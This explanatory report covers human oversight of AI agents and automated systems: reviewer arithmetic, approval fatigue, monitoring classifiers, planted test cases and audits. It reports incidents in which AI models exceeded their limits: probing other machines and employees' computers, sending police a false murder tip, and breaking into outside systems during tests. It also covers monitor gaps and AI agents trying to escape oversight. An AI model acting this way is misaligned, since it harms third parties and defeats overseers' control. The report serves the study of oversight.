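The time budget gets tighter when one person supervises several machines, because a machine that needs help may have to wait. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can run. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it ready to work alone again:

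fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot drives by itself for ten minutes, then needs two minutes of help to get around an obstacle. While it drives, the operator can help five other robots for two minutes each. Adding the first robot gives a fan-out of six.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes the operator can switch instantly between robots. In practice, the operator has to regain situation awareness each time by finding out where the robot is and what has gone wrong. If that takes 30 seconds, each robot needs two and a half minutes of the operator's time, and fan-out falls to five.

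The formula also assumes that the robots need help one after another, but sometimes two or three will need it at once. A standard queueing model can estimate the resulting delays. In the table below, driving still averages ten minutes and help two and a half, but both times vary at random (with exponential distributions).

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
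|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None |
| 2 | 38% | 0.5 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 1.2 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 2.0 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 3.1 minutes |

With five robots, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits more than three minutes on average. A manager who looked only at the operator's workload might add a sixth robot.

The effect of a wait depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A robot that stops on the pavement delivers its parcel late, but one that keeps moving uses up its time budget. As with drivers, the average wait understates the worst cases. With two robots, the average is only half a minute because four requests in five get help at once. The rest wait two and a half minutes on average, which is too long if the robot is rolling towards a road. Fan-out therefore measures how many robots a person can keep working, and the number that a person can keep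 safe may be much smaller.

The same calculation applies to a programmer who supervises AI agents. If each agent writes code for 30 minutes and the programmer then reviews it for five, the fan-out is seven. If better agents work for four hours at a time and the review still takes five minutes, the fan-out rises to 49.

But an agent that works eight times as long will usually produce more to check. If a proper review takes a tenth as long as the agent's work, the fan-out is 11, however long the agents run. A company that gives one programmer 49 agents is then relying on much shallower reviews, which make automation bias more likely.

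An agent's neglect time is also hard to know. A robot that is stuck usually stops, whereas an agent can go wrong while it appears to be working normally. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations where a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. A person who waits for such an agent to finish or ask for help will not learn in time that it needed attention.

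Monitoring software can watch every agent at once and call a person only when something looks wrong. The number of alerts then limits how many agents one person can supervise. If 100 agents each cause one alert in an eight-hour day, and each alert takes five minutes to investigate, the person has more than eight hours of work, even if every alert is false. The company could hire more people, or raise the threshold for an alert and miss more real problems.

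### Limits set in advance

Where nobody can react in time, people can turn to anticipatory oversight and decide beforehand what the machine may do.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where its unwanted trades built up, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. By the end, the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At a steady rate of growth, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No person could have acted on that limit in time, but a computer could have blocked the next order. Knight already had such automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

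The SEC's market access rule required brokers to have controls to stop orders above pre-set thresholds. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

A limit works only if it covers the right cases. Knight had a cap on the price of its orders, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It added safeguards to the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

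A limit can also be too strict. If Knight's software had stopped whenever the account passed $2 million, it might have stopped on ordinary busy days, and staff might then have raised the limit until it no longer protected them. So someone has to choose the limit from records of normal trading and check that the automatic stop works, since it can fail, as OpenAI's did in September.

Some limits give a person more time to step in instead of replacing the person. If the bank caps its refund software at €100 a second, a fault takes 100 minutes to cost €600,000. The analyst then has 99 minutes for a task that takes 11. However, the cap will also delay legitimate refunds on any day when customers are owed more than it allows.

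Other limits stop the machine automatically and leave a person to judge the situation afterwards. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Staff can investigate while the job is stopped, and if the alarm was false, they lose some training time.

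## Does a human check still help when the AI is very capable?

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer can make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule a correct answer.

### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its right answers. Review then removes errors in *e* × *h* of all cases and adds them in (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it lowers the total only if

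*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

A reviewer who corrects half of a system's errors can still increase total errors by overturning right answers. To reduce the total, the reviewer must overturn fewer than about 5.6% of the right answers if the system is wrong 10% of the time, and fewer than about 0.5% if it is wrong 1% of the time.

The table follows a loan officer who corrects half of the software's errors and overturns 3% of its right answers, over 10,000 applications.

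| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 270 | 770 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 285 | 535 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 297 | 347 |

The officer is equally skilled in every row, but does more harm than good once the software's error rate falls below about 5.7%. A more hesitant officer would do better in the last row. One who corrects only 20 of the 100 errors, but overturns one right answer in a thousand, reduces the total number of errors to about 90.

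More simply, the condition is that more than half of the reviewer's overrulings are right. A bank can therefore test its loan officers by rechecking a sample of the decisions they overruled, if it can find out whether the officers were right.

This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If they aren't, each side of the inequality has to be multiplied by the harm done by each error it counts. In the last row, the officer removes 50 errors and adds 297, which is worthwhile if each error removed would have done more than about six times as much harm as each one added. That could easily be true when an AI agent works on a company's computers. If the agent deletes the customer database, the company may never recover the data, whereas refusing a harmless command might waste a minute.

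Which errors the reviewer catches then matters more than how many. Suppose 90 of the software's 100 errors cost €100 each and the other ten cost €100,000 each. A reviewer who catches 50 of the €100 errors saves €5,000, while one who catches five of the €100,000 errors saves €500,000.

The formula also treats *h* as fixed. The vigilance research suggests that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, so *h* may fall as the system improves.

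### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination still beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

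The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Green and Chen had found the same weakness in 2019 with the kind of risk scores that courts use. People who saw a score made less accurate predictions about defendants than the score alone.

These results are now mostly out of date because the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate the strongest language models. Most of the experiments tested software that sorts cases into categories, and their results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one system.

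Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test with recent models. They collected 3,957 questions of the kind an overseer might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They put these to 416 paid online raters and two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Three raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

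Some raters worked unaided, and others had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater. The table gives *h* and *f*, calculated from the published results assuming the human answer always replaced the model's.

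| Model and raters | Model's errors that people got right (*h*) | Model's right answers that people got wrong (*f*) | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy of the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, unaided raters | 37% | 24% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet, raters who saw its possible answers | 21% | 16% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Gemini, unaided raters | 36% | 22% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini, raters who completed its partial answers | 22% | 11% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

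The human answer improves on the model's only in the last row, and only by about one percentage point. In both cases, raters with help agreed with the model more often than unaided raters did, whether it was right or wrong. They overturned fewer right answers but also corrected far fewer errors, and correcting errors is the main reason to have a reviewer. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two groups with help.

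Raters who had help often had little to decide. On one set of questions about world cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters seldom picked the right one. On a set of questions about lying models, they picked it only 11% of the time.

The unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The raters' mistakes also overlapped less with either model's mistakes than the two models' mistakes did with each other, so a human opinion added more to one model's answer than the other model's opinion did.

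When a person and a model disagree, it is hard to know which answer to trust. Shi and colleagues tested 260 pairings of people and models, using measures such as the model's confidence to choose between their answers. Even with the best rule for each pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the more accurate of the two alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. Combining people and AI helps only if their errors differ enough, and current models did not meet that condition on real forecasting questions.

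Shi and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the models, so error rates of about 35% are not typical of AI products. Their raters were not specialists in each subject, and the comparison between helped and unaided raters does not prove that the help caused the difference. But the formula implies that review would be less useful with a more accurate model. If Sonnet had been wrong only 5% of the time, raters with the same *h* and *f* would have corrected about 2 answers in every 100 and spoiled about 23.

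### Approving an agent's commands

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a long series of small actions instead of one answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this work gradually weakens the abilities it requires.

The argument starts with the user's double role. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault wants the job finished, but must also stop the agent if it does something dangerous. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than the programmer can read them. Its repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The programmer also writes less code and gets less practice at judging it, much like the plant operators Bainbridge described.

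Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success, the agent gets the same reward for a tired user's quick "yes" as for a careful one. The developer could end up training agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and rarely questioned.

This last step is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for fading skills comes from early studies and people's own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly to agents, though they may still adapt.

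The evidence for approval fatigue is better, and much of it comes from Anthropic. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off altogether.

Most of the commands may be harmless, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they do sometimes disagree with the agent. A plan may be easier to judge because users know what they wanted, while a single command can be hard to interpret even for a programmer.

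In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

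Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program that decides which actions to allow and which to block. It blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding the human check would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them. If the testers had been as good at spotting these as they were at spotting dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, an overlap similar to the one with THERP's second checker.

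The testers had no work of their own at stake, so programmers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. Still, the classifier seems to block few harmless commands. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the share it blocks, *f*, is about 0.4% in real use. Such a block also does less harm than a wrongly refused loan, because the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user.

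Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users on this setting no longer have to approve each command, so they are at most on the loop for most commands. The approval gate returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of deliberately hostile actions even after Anthropic had improved it.

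### Actions that nobody noticed

A reviewer can't stop an action they don't know about. On 18 July 2026, the Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On a police website, it filled in a form claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description", although the site gave no description.

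Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam marking had kept it from reaching investigators.

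The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The full gap was 81 days, but the dates do not show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with several other kinds of unintended action, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and accessing data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

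Almost anyone who saw the form before the model sent it would have stopped the tip, even without expertise and however capable the model was at other tasks. The hard part is finding one bad form among a vast number of ordinary actions.

In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for more serious incidents and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

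Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person working full time would have needed about 85 years to review them. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

A search on this scale would be impractical without AI, but it relies on one Claude model to recognise another's misconduct. Finding the four known cases is a useful but small test of the method, and it cannot reveal a kind of misconduct that Claude consistently overlooks. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone undetected for eleven months, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

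Dangerous actions by agents are not always rare. In a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases, so the rate is not a guide to everyday use.

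In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers do not want) was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

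The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. If the judgement is right, the main protection will weaken as models improve, unless monitoring and training improve enough to replace it.

That protection may already be weakening in one area. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more internal data, agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

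### Results that a machine can check

In some tasks, people can check the work of an AI system far more capable than they are. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions by fixed rules. The AI can search for the proof by any method, because the checker examines only the result. The checker can also verify proofs that are too long for anyone to read.

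In the formula, the checker's *h* for invalid steps is close to 100%. It may reject a correct argument that leaves out a step, but the AI then only has to try again. People still have to trust the checker, which is usually far simpler than the AI, and make sure that the AI proved the right statement.

That second job can be harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of payments by size, and proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this statement. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same payments as the input. Even then, the proof would not show that the customer wanted the payments sorted by date.

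Few tasks can be stated this exactly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend supplementing human review with automated checks for properties that do not require judgement. They also warn that experienced programmers sometimes assume code is correct because it has passed its tests. Unlike a proof, which covers every case its statement describes, tests cover only the cases somebody chose.

| Task | What a machine can check | What people still have to judge |
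|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement and its definitions express the intended claim |
| Program with a formal specification | Whether the program meets the specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Ordinary program | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Answer with sources | Whether a quotation appears in the source | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
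| Agent's action | Whether it breaks a precise written rule | Whether the user, and anyone else it affects, would accept it |
| Loan decision | Whether the file is complete and the sums are right | Whether the applicant will repay, and whether a refusal is fair |

AI can help with the lower rows by finding the cases that need a person's attention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who can then spend half an hour on one suspicious action instead of a second on each of 1,800. Unlike the help Shi and colleagues tested, this directs a person's attention without suggesting what to conclude. It still depends on the quality of the classifier, because the person never sees what the classifier misses.

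Neither a person nor a machine can check in advance the most important part of a loan decision, which is whether the applicant will repay. A loan officer who only rereads a file that a more accurate program has already scored will probably introduce more errors than they correct. But an officer who phones the applicant and learns that they started a new job last week has information the program lacks, and may be right to overrule it, however accurate it usually is.

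## What makes oversight work better?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose four conditions a person needs to do that effectively. One is access to the relevant facts. The loan officer who phones the applicant, for example, learns a fact that the software lacks.

### Four conditions

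- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who has barely slept may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that nobody could concentrate on it.
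- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of everyone involved.

All four are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, since this depends on the setting.

Suppose software proposes to grant or refuse housing benefit applications, and a caseworker must confirm or change 60 proposals in a 7.5-hour working day. That allows 7.5 minutes per case. Reading a whole file takes 15 minutes, and changing a proposal requires a report that takes another 20.

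| Condition | Does the caseworker meet it? |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes, because every change takes effect. It would fail if a manager routinely restored the software's proposals |
| Epistemic access | No, because there is time to read only half of each file |
| Self-control | Mostly, though perhaps not by the fiftieth case |
| Fitting intentions | Partly, because the caseworker wants fair decisions but also has to meet the quota |

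The clearest failure is in epistemic access. The quota also puts pressure on the caseworker's intentions, since reading a file and changing the proposal takes 35 minutes and leaves them nearly four cases behind. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let an output stand even when they doubt it. But having to explain a decision can also make people more careful. The office could ask for the same short note whether the caseworker confirms or changes a proposal, so that confirming is no longer the easy choice.

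Knowing which condition fails helps to avoid useless remedies. A quota of 30 cases would give this caseworker more time, while a course on automation bias would not. If the caseworker even then confirmed nearly every wrong proposal, the office would have to look for another cause, such as facts missing from the files.

### Oversight as a control loop

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions in a March 2026 framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. An employee who happens to notice a fault is not overseeing the system in this sense, because nobody assigned or trained them to do it.

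The framework separates the "task layer" from the "oversight layer". Each layer has a task, people, technology and an organisation, although some of these are optional. In the benefits office, the task layer would include the applications, the software, the caseworkers and the office's rules. The oversight layer might include a search for wrongful refusals, a log of changed proposals, a senior caseworker who reads the log, and the hours set aside for reading it.

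Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a control loop, like a thermostat's. The overseer monitors the task layer, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the result. Monitoring can fail because the information is unavailable or because the overseer misses or misreads it. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at the time.

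Intervening can do harm. An overseer who pauses an automatic insulin pump because of a false alarm may cause the high blood sugar that the pump was preventing. Gaube and colleagues say the risk of a wrong intervention affects whether an action is feasible. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding standards of effectiveness: taking over safely when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", in which the overseer corrects errors but leaves good outputs alone. Only their description of synergy explicitly requires oversight to reduce the risks of human intervention as well as those of the AI.

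Their general definition measures effectiveness by the reduction in harms "arising from the system operations". Read literally, this excludes any harm the overseer causes the patient by pausing the pump. A hospital should count that harm too, just as the earlier formula for human review counts right answers that a reviewer overturns.

Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The trials suggest that the template can help people find gaps in their plans, but did not test whether it reduces harm.

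### Judging before seeing the answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to notice evidence that fits it. Making people think about a case for a while before they decide partly counters this, according to research that Sterz and colleagues review, but people then like the system less. A stricter version hides the machine's answer until the overseer has reached a judgement.

In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians made their own judgement before seeing the model's, yet those who were right at first still switched to the model's wrong answer 35% of the time. People can therefore still give up a correct answer after judging first, but there is a record that they had one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests using such records to check how often reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's, and how often the two disagree.

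The drawback is that a caseworker who judged every application before seeing the software's proposal would have to do the whole job again, taking the full 15 minutes for each. An office without enough time for this could hide the proposal in a random tenth of cases, which would at least show how the caseworker decides without it.

### Planted test cases

Planted cases address the problem that people miss more failures when failures are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many other remedies have not worked. In experiments where people searched images for rare targets, showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and forcing them to wait before answering did not remove the effect. In one experiment, the effect disappeared when people picked out the item most like the target in every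 image, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was the target.

Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. In one condition, the researchers added 50 images with a T at random points and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with hardly any more false alarms. Adding a single batch of 50 test images halfway through, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

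In later experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os, and they improved more at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. The improvement seemed to come from making that letter appear more common, not from the feedback alone. So if a benefits office plants only cases with wrong incomes, its caseworkers may get better at finding wrong incomes but not unfamiliar kinds of error.

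Airports have for years tested X-ray screeners by adding stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of real luggage, then telling the screener whether the item was fake. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many fakes must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fakes.

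That figure may overstate the screeners' skill, because some fakes are easy to recognise. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged about 34% to have visible flaws or to show an unrealistic scene. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a purse where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the method still serves its purpose, but a screener who learns to spot fakes could get a high score without being good at finding real weapons.

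Researchers can also use planted errors to study people who supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

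The effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but an employer may need to plant errors regularly instead of relying on one memorable exercise.

### Second readers, uncertainty and smaller caseloads

The evidence for second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't, and they warn that the cost may be prohibitive. As with the valve checks in THERP, the same thing can also mislead both readers. A benefits office might therefore get more from a second caseworker who phones some applicants than from one who rereads every file.

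The system can also show how sure it is. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent benefits from confidence scores, but better results in some tasks from "conformal prediction", in which the software gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the software decides alone, and if it has several, a person picks one. At 95%, the set could still leave out the right answer in about 50 of every 1,000 cases, and a person restricted to the set could not correct those.

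How well a system selects cases for review also affects how much review it needs. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for measuring how much human review an AI agent needs to be reliable enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites one of its comparisons, between two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that good reviewers are not enough if the wrong outputs reach them.

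Psychological evidence supports rotation and smaller caseloads, since a half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's clock test. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference does not prove that participants who missed it would have done better with more time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on AI oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. This makes it hard to predict how many more errors caseworkers would catch with half as many cases.

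Layers of oversight depend on people passing problems on. For example, a radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake by a model has to tell the developers so they can fix it. The next layer also needs enough people to handle the problems it receives. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, reviewing them at that rate would take nearly two years, though the company could probably speed up in an emergency.

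### What overseers say about the work

An overseer who finds the job pointless may stop doing it properly, so researchers have also studied what the work is like. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* with 12 experienced graders from computer science and psychology. The graders worked in four groups of three, and each group met for two two-hour sessions. They first had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what had helped or frustrated them, and designed a better interface on paper.

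Most of the graders first regraded every answer and compared their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to focus on a few important cases. One looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group did. Another checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. A grader's choice of cases can affect fairness, because checking only failed tests can raise marks but never lower them.

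The graders wanted to understand their role and the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people or with the AI. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests so that users would not feel obliged to grade each one. From these wishes and research on job design, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues derived twelve points for designers to consider. Some can conflict. For example, a friendly, human-like AI may make the job less lonely but may also bias the overseer. The workshops did not measure whether the proposed designs would help people find more errors.

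The three-month study of university tutors by Faas and colleagues, published in October 2026, put some of these ideas into practice. The researchers followed the eight tutors through twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. After two months, they introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
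- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- messages to students
- the one revision of the AI assistant's instructions

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. The filter let them choose more interesting conversations, and one tutor said that sharing created "a sense of community". In the questionnaires, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But the work was still repetitive, and they still had doubts about the effect of their comments. The number of cases alone doesn't explain these problems, because the tutors had described the workload as manageable.

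The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, about how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can solve this problem, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as good behaviour. An interface can only display that standard and show where the tutors' judgements differ. Like the workshops, the study shows how the work felt, but not whether the tutors became better at catching mistakes.

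### Attacks on the overseer

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (*Secure Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) point out that an attacker who wants to misuse an AI system may target the people who oversee it. The attacker could be a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent trying to escape oversight. Ditz and colleagues use threat modelling, a standard security method in which analysts map how information moves through a system, look for places where someone could interfere, and plan defences.

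An attacker could target any of Sterz and colleagues' conditions by falsifying the information on the overseer's screen (epistemic access), blocking the command to stop the system (causal power), threatening the overseer (self-control) or offering a bribe (fitting intentions). Defences include ordinary computer security, such as encryption and simulated attacks, and measures for people, such as training them to recognise manipulation. The analysis does not estimate how often attackers exploit these weaknesses.

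### How could an auditor test oversight?

The simplest audit uses a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give example checks based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. These checks are quick, but the caseworker with 60 cases a day could pass them all.

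A more demanding audit tests what the overseer does. An auditor could add 50 invented applications that the software has wrongly refused to the caseworker's queue. If the caseworker corrects 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 46% to 72%. The auditor would also need to add correct proposals and count how many the caseworker overturns, since a caseworker who overturned every proposal would catch every mistake.

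As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it. It also recommends regularly testing reviewers without the machine's help to see whether they can still do the task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording the defects that people find in AI-generated work, how long they took to find them, and whether anyone had reviewed the work. If reviewed work has as many defects as similar unreviewed work, the review is probably achieving little.

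When software screens the work first, the auditor has to test the software and its human reviewers together. Suppose monitoring software flags 90 of 100 planted flaws, and the people reviewing its alerts recognise 72 of those. Each stage catches at least 80% of what reaches it, but together they miss 28 of the 100 flaws. Pistillo and colleagues propose this kind of overall miss rate as a measure for AI companies, and also want companies to report how long it takes to flag, review and fix a problem. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for hours.

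US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories, for example, must analyse samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't. Apollo Research has tested monitoring software, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review monitoring alerts at AI companies. They caution that such tests probably overstate how well people perform in real life, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Overseers' own assessments of their performance are even less reliable. In the coding experiment, participants who missed a silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

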